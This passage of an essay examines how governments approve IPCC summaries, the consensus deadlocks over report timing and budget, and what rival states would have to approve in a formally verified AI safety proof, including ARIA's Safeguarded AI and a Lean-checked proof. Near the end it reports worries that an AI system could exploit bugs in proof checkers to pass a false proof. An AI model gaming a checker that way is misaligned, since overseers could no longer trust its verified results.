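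The authors' agreement only weakly supports this defence. In an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Stavins later said he had given in because refusing would have "brought down the house of cards". An author who consents for that reason has confirmed that the remaining sentences are tolerable, but not that they represent the chapter fairly.

Other participants drew different lessons in an exchange in *Science* that Pidcock summarises. The political scientist David Victor and colleagues complained that a small number of countries could block findings that many scientists agreed were robust. Navroz Dubash and two other lead authors still wanted to keep government approval because it distinguishes the IPCC from the many other technical reports. They wanted authors to engage with the political implications of their findings.

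#### The box on dangerous climate change

Six months later, governments met in Copenhagen to approve the summary of the Synthesis Report. The draft included a 156-word box of information relevant to Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which commits countries to preventing dangerous human interference with the climate. Governments could not agree on what the box should contain and dropped it. The dispute was one reason the session ended a day late, according to *No consensus on key messages from IPCC to UNFCCC* (Raman, 2014).

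The subject alone can't explain this failure, because in March of the same year governments had approved, after long discussion, a much longer box on the same article in the impacts summary. Mach and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the mood of a session and how its chairs manage it, so both can affect what stays in a summary.

### Wording disputes in 2023

Delegates at IPCC-58 in 2023 also argued about responsibility for emissions, but in several cases they added text instead of cutting it.

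Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out, according to the journalist Ajit Niranjan, quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. The approved opening statement attributes warming to human activities, "principally through emissions of greenhouse gases", and lists "unsustainable energy use" among the sources of those emissions, which is an accurate but indirect way to refer to coal, oil and gas. The summary does mention fossil fuels elsewhere, for example in a finding on future emissions from existing fossil fuel infrastructure. Because Finland proposed the line, the objection blocked an addition rather than removing text from the authors' draft.

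The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) describes a related dispute over a draft sentence that named carbon dioxide and methane in brackets. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted the brackets deleted. An attempt to rank the gases with "followed by" had already failed, and a huddle eventually moved the information to a new footnote giving each gas's exact contribution. The change added detail for readers who check the footnote but left less information in the sentence itself.

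Another paragraph concerned human emissions of carbon dioxide since 1850. The draft focused on 1990 to 2019, which accounts for 42 per cent of the total. India, supported by five other countries, wanted the summary to include the 58 per cent emitted before 1990. New Zealand, the United States and Australia replied that emissions had accelerated in the recent period. The dates matter politically because a later starting point leaves out much of what the early industrialisers emitted. The authors confirmed that giving both numbers would be accurate, and the plenary included both.

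India also asked for language on equity and climate justice, supported by finance, in the paragraph on observed warming. Brazil and South Africa backed the request, but the plenary approved the paragraph without that language. The text lost nothing through this refusal, since the paragraph reported temperature measurements and India was asking for a principle from the climate treaty. The opening statement does refer to "unequal historical and ongoing contributions" to emissions.

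### Kinds of change, and which of them are dilution

*Dilution* here means a loss of content or precision for political rather than evidential reasons. A change in a text's length therefore does not establish whether it has been diluted.

| Kind of change | Example | Is it dilution? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Most of the section on international cooperation, 2014 | Yes, if the objection is political |
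| Avoided categories | Emissions by income group, 2014 | Yes |
| Deliberate vagueness | The Kyoto Protocol "offers lessons", 2014 | Yes |
| Added qualification | Cap and trade works "in principle", 2014 | Only if the caveat is uninformative |
| Added examples | Both shares of historical emissions, 2023 | No, but they can bury a message |
| Clarification | Dates for climate finance figures, 2014 | No |

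When approval makes a sentence vague instead of deleting it, the loss is easy to overlook. In Berlin, governments approved a statement that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions, offers lessons about participation, implementation and environmental effectiveness. The statement leaves out whether the treaty worked. The authors had also written that many renewable energy technologies still needed policy support, and gave carbon pricing as an example. Bolivia, Venezuela and Argentina preferred to give no examples, and the approved sentence mentions only "direct and/or indirect support", so a government looking for policy advice would learn almost nothing from it.

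Qualifications need to be judged one at a time. At Saudi Arabia's request, the plenary added that the implementation of cap and trade (a market in emission permits) "depends on national circumstances". That is true of every policy, so the caveat weakens the sentence without informing the reader. Bolivia and Saudi Arabia also obtained a warning that the models behind the mitigation scenarios have limitations and that developments outside their range are possible. This caveat is informative even if the two governments had political motives, because readers tend to mistake the range of model results for the range of possible futures.

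Governments sometimes change the meaning of a finding by changing a single word. In the Berlin draft, the barriers to large-scale bioenergy included "risks and concerns" about food security, biodiversity and livelihoods. Brazil objected to the negative tone and had "risks" deleted, so the text mentioned only people's worries about these effects. The United States sought a similar change for nuclear power, preferring "concerns about operational safety". Belgium and Austria resisted, and the approved text included both the operational risks and the associated concerns. The outcome seems to have depended on which countries were prepared to argue, rather than on the evidence about bioenergy and reactors.

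A change that appears to weaken the text can bring it closer to what the authors meant. The authors had written with high confidence that "more than half" of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, dated from the last 40 years. China asked how they could be so confident when emissions from forestry and land use were so uncertain. The authors explained that they were confident in the general finding, not the exact tonnages. The approved sentence says "about half" and omits the tonnages, which readers can work out from the following sentences. China may have had political reasons to ask, but its question was about evidence, and the new wording matched the authors' explanation better.

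Many changes simply made the text more exact, since delegates looking for problems are evidently good at finding loose wording. Peru had the years 2011 and 2012 added to an estimate of public climate finance. Japan noticed that a claim about replacing coal plants with gas applied only to the current world average coal plant, as in the underlying report.

Additions can also make the text less clear. Field said that some sentences ended up "like Christmas trees", hung with qualifying statements. At IPCC-58, Norway and India warned that one more temperature figure would overload a paragraph and dilute its message. The paragraph would have lost no content, but a busy minister might still have missed the main point.

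### False sentences or missing ones

De Pryck quotes Sir John Houghton, a former member of the IPCC's Bureau, who wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed a summary for political or ideological reasons. Stavins's account of Berlin is hard to reconcile with his claim. *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*, from Inside Climate News, makes the opposite claim, citing press reports that some of the changes made in 2023 "directly contradict scientific evidence". But the changes it describes weaken or omit references to the harm done by fossil fuels and meat and present carbon capture more favourably, which can mislead readers without making any sentence false.

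The Berlin text on fossil fuel subsidies comes closer to an unsupported claim. The authors had written that reducing these subsidies could cut emissions at "negative social cost" (society would be better off overall). Saudi Arabia objected to singling out fossil fuels. The authors replied that there was no such literature on subsidies in other sectors, but after long informal consultations they offered a broader text. The plenary approved a sentence about subsidies for "GHG [greenhouse gas]-related activities in various sectors", and dropped both the phrase on social cost and a footnote with projected emission cuts. The broader sentence is plausible, but the evidence for it came mostly from one sector. The authors' revised text did include a statement that most recent studies concerned fossil fuels, but this only partly solves the problem.

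In an older and more serious case, some authors dissociated themselves from the summary after changes to the second assessment's text on the "value of statistical life". The phrase refers to economists' calculations that put different values on human lives in different countries. This happened in the 1990s, before the IPCC adopted its present procedures, but it shows that authors cannot always stop a change they consider unacceptable.

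Even so, most of the evidence suggests that approval leads to omissions rather than false statements. Field says that the summary he worked on was entirely consistent with the science, and the co-chairs in Berlin defended theirs in similar terms, but they would be expected to defend their own summaries. Stavins's account is stronger evidence because he was angry and had reason to report a false sentence if governments had forced one on him, yet he complained about what they had removed. In Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Field compared the process to a pair of valves, where scientists can move findings into or out of the summary but governments can only move them out. This fits the growth that Mach and colleagues measured, because governments can request additions but need the authors to supply them.

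An omission can still mislead readers when the remaining text is correct. The approved mitigation summary of 2014 identifies economic and population growth as the main drivers of rising emissions from fossil fuels, but without the income-group figures, readers can't tell which groups of countries that growth was taking place in. The missing material is in the chapters, but few policymakers will look for it there, particularly after the plenary removed the references.

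Comparisons of drafts with final texts also miss whatever authors drop in advance. *The Final Stage of IPCC AR5* (Stavins, 2014) reports that when the lead authors prepared for Copenhagen, they left the material deleted in Berlin out of the new draft summary because they saw no point in trying again. Stavins called this "self-censorship".

He put all the lost text on international cooperation into the longer Synthesis Report, which governments adopt section by section. Over several days he met nearly a dozen delegations individually and answered their objections by adding accurate sentences from the chapters. He had to delete only one sentence.

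## What approval gives, and what happens when consensus fails

Stavins let governments cut most of the section on international cooperation in 2014 because he feared that the whole summary would otherwise fail to win approval. His choice makes sense only if a weaker text that governments approve does more good than a stronger text that they don't.

### Ownership of the findings

The usual argument for approval is that once a government has agreed to a finding, it can't easily dispute it in other multilateral talks, particularly those under the UN climate convention. Rajendra Pachauri, who then chaired the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest assessment and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". In a 2015 passage quoted by De Pryck, Chris Field and Vicente Barros, who co-chaired the working group on impacts for the fifth assessment, credit approval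 sessions with creating "broadly shared ownership of scientific knowledge on climate change", which they consider a key contribution to the influence of IPCC reports.

If a delegation at the climate talks argues that the warming may be natural, other delegations can reply that its own government let a sentence saying the opposite pass in 2021, when its delegate could have objected. The government can change its mind, but it would have to explain why.

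Governments behave as if this pressure were real. Hughes reports in *The Politics of Approval*, based on interviews and observation of approval sessions, that delegates send photographs of proposed wording home or phone a minister for instructions. They probably would not do this for a text that had no consequences. At the 1995 Madrid session, Saudi Arabia dropped its persistent objection to a sentence when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. De Pryck notes that civil society groups have also used approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits, a use that governments may not want.

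This doesn't show how much of the influence comes from approval. The 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming is probably the clearest case of an IPCC report shaping negotiations. According to Hughes, scientists had paid little attention to the 1.5°C limit before the Paris Agreement of 2015, and the report made it a legitimate subject for research and diplomacy. But governments had invited the IPCC to write the report, so they were already interested. Text that governments never approved line by line has also influenced them. A box in a chapter of the 2007 mitigation report suggested how developed and developing countries might divide emission cuts, and it shaped the discussion at that year's Bali climate summit, although negotiators eventually rejected the approach. Pachauri, Field and Barros had also all helped run the process they were praising.

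The 2018 report provided a test of the argument. Governments approved its summary in October. At the COP24 climate summit in December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to let the conference "welcome" the report, because they were concerned that others would use it to call for more stringent action. They disputed how the conference should receive the report, not how much damage half a degree of warming does, which gives Field and Barros some support. But the dispute also shows that approving the summary had committed the four governments to little.

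De Pryck's main criticism is that governments can make a report less relevant to policy as they make it their own. She distinguishes two ideas of consensus that coexist in the IPCC. One is convergence on the most robust conclusions, and the other is accommodation of every party's concerns so that everyone keeps supporting the text. The second encourages vague terms and caveats and discourages any sentence that implicates a particular actor or sector. The resulting account of climate change is global and abstract, and national or local officials find it hard to use. De Pryck adds that the reports may help preserve the international status quo by avoiding the most relevant geopolitical questions.

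The criticism applies to some findings much more than others. Governments approved the carbon budget in 2013 despite strong opposition, although it is precise and awkward for them. But they removed the comparison of emissions by income group and most of the assessment of climate treaties, the findings that bore most directly on what each country should do next. Approval therefore seems to give governments real ownership of findings about the climate, but much less of findings about themselves. Even when findings are approved, countries often struggle to agree in climate negotiations on which of them matter.

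### Who does the approving

Shared ownership also depends on governments taking part in the work. Hughes compiled attendance at the sessions that approved the Synthesis Report summaries. On average, 111 governments attended, with 2.5 delegates each. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of these sessions, 104 relied on a single delegate. Only 42 attended every session Hughes counted.

A lone delegate can't be in the plenary and a contact group at once, or stay alert through several nights in a row. An experienced delegate told Hughes that a country needs no more than three or four people, "maybe five", as long as they have a range of expertise. Only 31 countries have averaged more than two delegates. Contact groups and huddles take place in English outside the interpreters' working hours.

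Preparation matters as much as attendance. The final draft often reaches governments a day before the session opens, and occasionally an hour before. By then, well-resourced governments have had several departments and outside experts study the earlier drafts. In an IPCC survey, six of 19 developing countries and economies in transition said they had done no government review of any product of the third or fourth assessment, compared with one in eight developed countries. The sample is tiny, and Hughes suspects the true gap is wider. Without such a review, a delegate can comment on a paragraph's general message but will struggle to challenge the authors on a technical point.

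The same pattern appears in who speaks. Hughes counted how often the Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentioned each government in its summaries of the three working group approvals of the sixth assessment. About 30 of the 100 or so governments present did most of the talking. The European Union and its members accounted for 24 per cent of recorded interventions, India for 15, Saudi Arabia for 11 and the United States for 9. These figures measure talk, not influence, and the Bulletin doesn't attribute what delegates say in contact groups and huddles. Delegation size alone explains little. Japan has sent the largest delegations, averaging 15 people, yet it intervened far less than India, which has averaged fewer than three.

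Experience explains more of a delegation's influence. David Warrilow attended for the United Kingdom from 1995 to 2016, and chairs and other delegates sought his opinion on almost everything. Mohammad Al Sabban led Saudi Arabia's delegation in the early assessments and was also its chief negotiator at the climate talks for 22 years. Both knew the procedures well enough to use them to their governments' advantage. A country with only one delegate cannot avoid missing some huddles, but participants associate the Saudi delegation with missing them as a tactic, then reopening the agreed text in plenary on the grounds that it took no part in the discussion.

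Reducing the role of governments would not necessarily make the process fairer, because authorship is unequal too. Fourteen countries supplied 60 per cent of the authors who drafted the summaries of the fifth and sixth assessments, and the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom together supplied a third. Hughes argues that approval lets developing countries contest how scientists from richer countries have framed the problem. Small states can do this if they have help. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago made 6 per cent of the recorded interventions in the sixth assessment, twice China's share, and often spoke in support of the authors. At its first Synthesis Report approval, Saint Kitts and Nevis registered four participants, three of them from Climate Analytics, a policy institute.

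All this weakens the claim that approval gives every government ownership of a text. Under consensus, a delegate who went home on Friday is counted as agreeing to sentences approved on Sunday morning. That delegate's government has formally consented, but it seems to have little reason to feel bound by sentences its delegate never saw.

### The summary that GEO-7 lost

Disagreement among governments has nearly kept the IPCC from approving an entire document. In 1990 the plenary did not approve the chair's synthesis of the first assessment. The session ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium, and governments settled for extracts from the working groups' summaries. In 1995 the dispute over the value of statistical life forced the IPCC to hold an additional session before governments reached agreement.

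The UN Environment Programme also asks its member states to approve a summary for policymakers of its Global Environment Outlook, an assessment of the state of the environment as a whole. In October 2025 governments met in Nairobi to approve the summary of the seventh edition, GEO-7, and could not agree. The *Guardian* listed Saudi Arabia, Iran, Russia, Turkey and Argentina among the countries that objected strongly to references to fossil fuels, plastics and eating less meat, among other things. The United States was absent for most of the meeting. Robert Watson, a co-chair of the assessment, told the BBC that US officials joined by teleconference at the very end to say they could not agree with most of the report. He accused a small number of countries of hijacking the process.

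The scientists would not weaken their findings to save the summary, so the full report appeared in December without one, its chapters intact. This left about a thousand pages and no short version that governments had agreed to and that others could quote back at them. The objecting governments avoided committing not only to the sentences on fossil fuels, plastics and meat, but also to the findings that nobody had disputed.

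The authors in Berlin made the opposite choice in 2014. Which choice is better depends partly on what the objectors want. A threat to resign, like the one over the paragraph on climate justice, works only on delegates who want a summary. A government that would be content with no summary has no reason to give way, and under a consensus rule its refusal is enough to block approval.

### How a dispute about dates threatened the IPCC

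Since 2024 governments have been deadlocked over the timing of IPCC reports, not the content of any summary. They disagree about whether all three working group reports of the seventh assessment should appear in time for the second *global stocktake*, a formal assessment of the world's collective progress on climate change that the Paris Agreement provides for every five years. The second stocktake is due to conclude at the COP33 summit in late 2028. IPCC assessments have run on a cycle of about seven years, so the two don't coincide. The Panel began to consider how to align them in 2017, but the task group it set up also ended in deadlock, as Bomzan recounts.

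Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want the reports finished in 2028. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted this. Climate Analytics (2025) describes the supporters of the 2028 dates as a majority of countries across regions and levels of development. Its staff have served on a small island state's delegation, so it is not neutral, but other accounts describe the two camps in much the same way.

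The Panel met in Addis Ababa in October 2026 for its sixth attempt. Jim Skea, the chair, set up a contact group only on the second day, and it was the penultimate day before the group worked beyond its allotted time. It then produced seven options and reduced them to four:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
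| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The options hardly differ on the physical science report. Between options 1 and 3, the date of the impacts report differs by nine months and that of the mitigation report by ten. None of the four would deliver all the reports before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed a schedule that would have met that deadline, with the last report in April, but it did not make the final list.

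The countries that want more time say they are protecting the quality of the reports and the participation of developing countries. India told the meeting that it was concerned about the representation of scientists from developing countries, and that the IPCC's work goes beyond serving one monitoring exercise. Saudi Arabia pointed to overlapping reviews and many governments' limited capacity. Russia called option 3 "the ideal one" and saw little risk that authors would leave or the literature would go out of date. These arguments have weight, because many governments already struggle to review drafts. But the least developed countries and the small island states have the least capacity, and most of them want the faster schedule. A late mitigation report would also leave the stocktake without the IPCC's latest findings on how to cut emissions, which suits a country that exports oil.

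Requiring consensus on a deadline favors countries that want a later one. When governments can't agree on a sentence, it is left out, and supporters and opponents can at least see what they have lost. But disagreement over a date uses up the time needed to meet the earlier one. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting, IPCC chair Jim Skea had warned that finishing the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. A country that wanted later dates could therefore keep disagreeing until the earlier ones became impossible, without having to persuade anyone.

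#### From the timetable to the budget

The dispute spread to the budget because the Panel also adopts that by consensus. A budget funds author meetings and approval sessions in particular years, so almost any budget favours one timetable over another, and countries began to object to budget proposals for that reason.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025) reports that positions remained entrenched at the October 2025 session, even though the Panel had a compromise with longer timelines to consider. The chair fell back on a budget for 2026 alone, which governments adopted on the final evening. The next session, in Bangkok in March 2026, was supposed to be a business meeting, and its provisional agenda left out the report dates. Saudi Arabia, China, India, Russia and several other countries objected. Saudi Arabia warned that putting the issue off "risked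 a scenario in which the budget would not be approved", according to Carbon Brief. The Panel added the item to the agenda but failed to settle it. In October 2026, the Panel failed to agree on either the report dates or the budget, and Skea suspended the meeting.

The IPCC then had about ten weeks of authorised spending left. It still had some money, but Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, said that without an agreed budget the secretariat is not allowed to spend it on everyday activities, author meetings or sessions of the Panel. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported in November that scientists working on the new reports had warned about the funding shortage and the timelines in an open letter. A disagreement over nine or ten months in the schedules of two reports had nearly halted much of the IPCC's work.

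Governments resumed the session online from 1 to 3 December. More than 30 African countries had written to the secretariat beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections, time differences and a lack of suitable facilities. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries could take part. The meeting ran into the early hours of 4 December and produced a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise" in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

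The IPCC announced that work could continue on all planned reports. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science working group, called the announcement optimistic and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. Observers told Carbon Brief that the decision covers activities up to the next session, in Singapore in March 2027, and defers other milestones. The Panel will also return to the timetable at that session. If Skea's deadline was accurate, the states that wanted later dates will have got them by then without a Panel decision. The rules allow votes on procedural questions, and a publication date looks like one, but the Panel has kept to consensus.

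#### The United States

Ownership is also limited because a later government can abandon it, as the US position shows. The United States contributed more drafting authors to the summaries of the fifth and sixth assessments than any other country, and its delegation was among the most active at the approvals of the sixth. It then stopped attending, and its envoys skipped the session in China in early 2025, according to AFP's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* (2025).

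On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026). It covers 66 bodies, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) notes that the memorandum defines withdrawal from UN entities as ceasing to participate in or fund them. Since IPCC membership comes with UN membership, the United States has probably given up its role in the IPCC's work but kept its seat. A future administration could presumably send delegates again.

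The withdrawal has worsened the IPCC's funding problem, putting its budget under significant pressure by the March session, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). It also removes a possible objector, which might make the next summaries easier to approve. But those summaries would lack the consent of the United States, the country that has emitted the most carbon dioxide, and nobody could remind its negotiators that they had agreed to the text. Earlier US delegations did agree to such text, including the 2021 sentence on human influence, but this did not prevent the withdrawal.

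### A scientific panel whose text governments do not approve

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose summaries don't go through line-by-line government approval as the IPCC's do. Governments had disagreed in the negotiations about how much influence they should have over the panel, and the founding resolution gives them a say in who sits on it but not in what it writes. The Secretary-General proposes 40 experts after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Their annual summary has to be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, much like an IPCC summary.

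The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the Associated Press quoted a US diplomat who called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Because the appointments needed only a majority, the panel started work despite the US objection, which could have left it without members under a consensus rule.

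The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva in July, five months after the vote, and in September it published a brief on an AI incident from that summer. The IPCC chose the authors of its current assessment in August 2025 and will publish the first working group report in April 2028 at the earliest, under any of the four options. Much of this difference comes from scale, since a preliminary report by 40 people is far less work than three volumes of more than a thousand pages each. The September brief is the fairer comparison. If it had needed two rounds of government comments and a week-long approval session, as an IPCC summary does, it could not have appeared in September, and delegates from the countries involved in the incident would have had good reason to argue over how it was described.

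Independence also protects the panel from the kind of deadlock that has affected the IPCC's timetable. A government that dislikes a finding can criticise it in public but can't delay publication by refusing to agree. Governments still have influence because they provide the panel's mandate and will vote on its next members. That influence is slower and less precise than the power to delete a sentence, and outsiders can see it more easily.

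Without approval of its findings, the panel probably gets less commitment from governments. The 117 governments that voted for the panel accepted its membership, but none has agreed to any of its findings. A government can quote the panel when convenient and otherwise call its conclusions the opinion of 40 individuals. The American record at the IPCC suggests that approval would add little commitment from a government that has decided to leave. It would probably add more from one that stays in the negotiations and wants to look consistent, as Saudi Arabia did when it withdrew its objection in Madrid.

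The UN's choice seems right for general evidence about AI, because the technology changes faster than a plenary can approve text, and governments can use good advice without first agreeing to it. But a state that receives a proof about a rival's data centre has to decide whether to rely on it, and an expert panel can't make that decision for it, however quickly the panel reports.

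## What governments would have to approve in an AI safety proof

A state that receives a proof about a rival's data centre has to make separate decisions about the definitions, engineering claims, measurements and political choices behind it. No single group of people is competent to judge them all. If a plenary went through all of it line by line, diplomats would end up arguing about wiring, and engineers would have to defend choices about risk that nobody had authorised them to make.

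### The layers of the package

The two states that have capped each customer's computing power first have to agree on what the words mean. Two companies with the same owner could count as one customer or as two, and the states can't settle this by measurement because the answer depends on what the cap is for. They then have to approve the causal structure, which records what affects what, such as that the software assigns jobs to chips, the chips draw power, and a technician can move a cable. The parameters are the numbers attached to this structure, such as how often a power meter fails, along with the uncertainty in each number.

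The list of hazards contains the events the guarantee has to cover, such as a customer splitting one job among several accounts. Once engineers establish that such an event is possible, governments have to decide whether it matters. The thresholds set the acceptable risk, perhaps a one-in-a-million chance per year that a breach goes unnoticed. The last two layers are the proof and the program that checks it.

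| Layer | Kind of question | Who could judge it | Nearest IPCC counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and scope | Mostly value, within the limits of what engineers can measure | Governments, with engineers | Report outline, which governments negotiate |
| Causal structure | Fact | Engineers and scientists in the field | Climate models, which governments do not endorse |
| Parameters and their uncertainty | Fact, with judgement where data are thin | People who test the equipment; statisticians | Chapters, with the authors' confidence levels |
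| List of hazards | Fact and value | Experts on what can happen, governments on what matters | SPM text |
| Acceptable-risk thresholds | Value | Governments | None; the IPCC leaves such choices to treaty talks |
| Proof | Machine checking | A checking program | None |
| Checking program | Machine checking, plus specialist review | Each state's own programmers and logicians | None |

Only the definitions and the list of hazards resemble text that governments negotiate at the IPCC. Governments have the best claim to decide the thresholds, but the IPCC offers no precedent for this. Diplomats can contribute least to the causal structure and the parameters.

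Facts and value judgments are also hard to separate in practice. If tests show that a meter's failure rate is between one and five in 10,000, that range is a fact, but using five in the model is a choice to be cautious. A government that wanted its rival's system to fail certification could ask for ten and justify it as caution.

### How much of a model people can inspect

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Their levels also differ in how much a government could examine:

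| Level | World model | What a government could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Nothing |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Test results |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full | Every line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | The physics and the assumed starting conditions |
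| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

Line-by-line approval makes sense only at Levels 3 and 4, because a black-box simulator has no meaningful lines to approve. Governments could still dispute a Level 4 model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the laws of physics alone aren't enough to work out whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Level 5 avoids arguments about the world, but few useful claims about a data centre would hold in every possible world. A single package can mix levels, with a strict model of the chips and a looser one of the staff.

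The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. At Level 2, a black-box AI system interprets a specification in ordinary language. Delegates would probably find this kind easiest to negotiate because it would read like a treaty, but its meaning would depend on a system none of them could inspect. At Level 3, people write limited properties by hand in a formal language, and a cap on computing power could be one. A Level 4 specification is formal at the top but uses neural networks to recognise human concepts. A delegation could approve the line "no person is harmed" without knowing what the network classifies as harm.

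At Level 5, AI systems assemble the specification from parts that people have audited. Level 6 means hand-written rules for comprehensive safety, and Level 7 would encode everything humans might want in all contexts. Governments are unlikely to agree on a Level 7 specification, given that they needed a footnote to settle where southern Mexico belongs.

### A plan for checking a world model line by line

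The proposal closest to IPCC approval predates the guaranteed safe AI paper. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by that paper's first author, David "davidad" Dalrymple, is an early draft of the plan. Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread, explains the plan in more detail. AI systems close to human level would write a formal world model that combined existing scientific theories at many scales, from quantum chemistry upwards, and people would then verify the model line by line.

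A version-control system, like those programmers use for shared text, would record every change and who made it. It would also store each stakeholder's approvals and disapprovals, along with the discussions behind them. In davidad's draft, it would even show where people defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. A second system would do the same for preferences, which people would have to revise whenever the world model they were based on changed.

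This would record consent better than the IPCC does. The system would show, for example, that a delegate who left early had never reviewed the final text, and a small state could openly record that it had relied on another state's experts. The plan also departs from consensus. A program would calculate how much each stakeholder stood to gain from each candidate policy (a strategy for the AI system to follow) and propose a bargain. Stakeholders would then decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by weighted majority vote. Kolly and Segerie saw the politics as a weakness, asking whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each would get.

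The mathematics was another obstacle, because the plan relied on infra-Bayesianism, a way of reasoning about the worst case across many possible models. Kolly and Segerie reported that Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, claimed only three people in the world fully understood the main series of texts on it. Nearly 200 delegations could hardly check a model written in that notation line by line.

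The draft addresses the objection that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. In reply, davidad hoped the best formal descriptions would be very compact, and pointed to Google, where at least three people had reviewed each of several billion lines of code. But Google's reviewers work for the same company, and each can read a small part and trust colleagues with the rest, while rival governments want a proof because they lack that trust.

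#### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The plan developed into Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first thesis, published in early 2024, proposed demonstrating AI that works under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. The demonstrations also had a political aim, which was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

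ARIA has since given up on reaching that consensus in time. The second version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Under it, ARIA moves £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general tools for modelling and proof. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that AI progress was faster than originally projected. The programme had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did.

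The programme has £59 million in funding and will end in late 2027. Nora Ammann now directs it, with davidad as technical adviser, and it concentrates on cybersecurity. Eight new projects, sharing £22 million, will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA still funds much of what the original plan proposed, including versioned storage for models and proofs, interfaces that help people find hidden assumptions, and research on how groups with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification. Ammann expects this human side of the work to matter more as AI systems take over the proving, because trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A certifying plenary could use these tools, but ARIA no longer counts on governments to agree on how to use them.

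### Why nobody has to read the proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for people. States can therefore rely on a proof even if an AI system wrote it and no human has read it.

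The largest demonstration so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines long and uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

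They applied four tests from a blog post published nine days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The tests were whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid. Computers did nearly all the checking for the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement. Several checking programs written in different languages then accepted the export, which contained no running code that could interfere with them.

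Only the meaning of the statement needed human judgement, and experts had already judged it. The statement was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have worded it to suit Alpöge's proof. States would gain similar protection if they agreed on a safety specification before any of them had a system to certify.

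People could certify the result well before they could explain it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) checked it again with a second, independently written program, which went through 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results without finding an error. Rubinstein also used AI to help draft a human-readable guide. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

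The program that checks the proof needs more scrutiny than the proof itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's own. Some users worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner had seen no system do this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner built one with a proof that it can never accept a false statement, and the community used it to check the Riemann proof. Rival states could each run their own checker, so a plenary would have nothing to negotiate about the checking.

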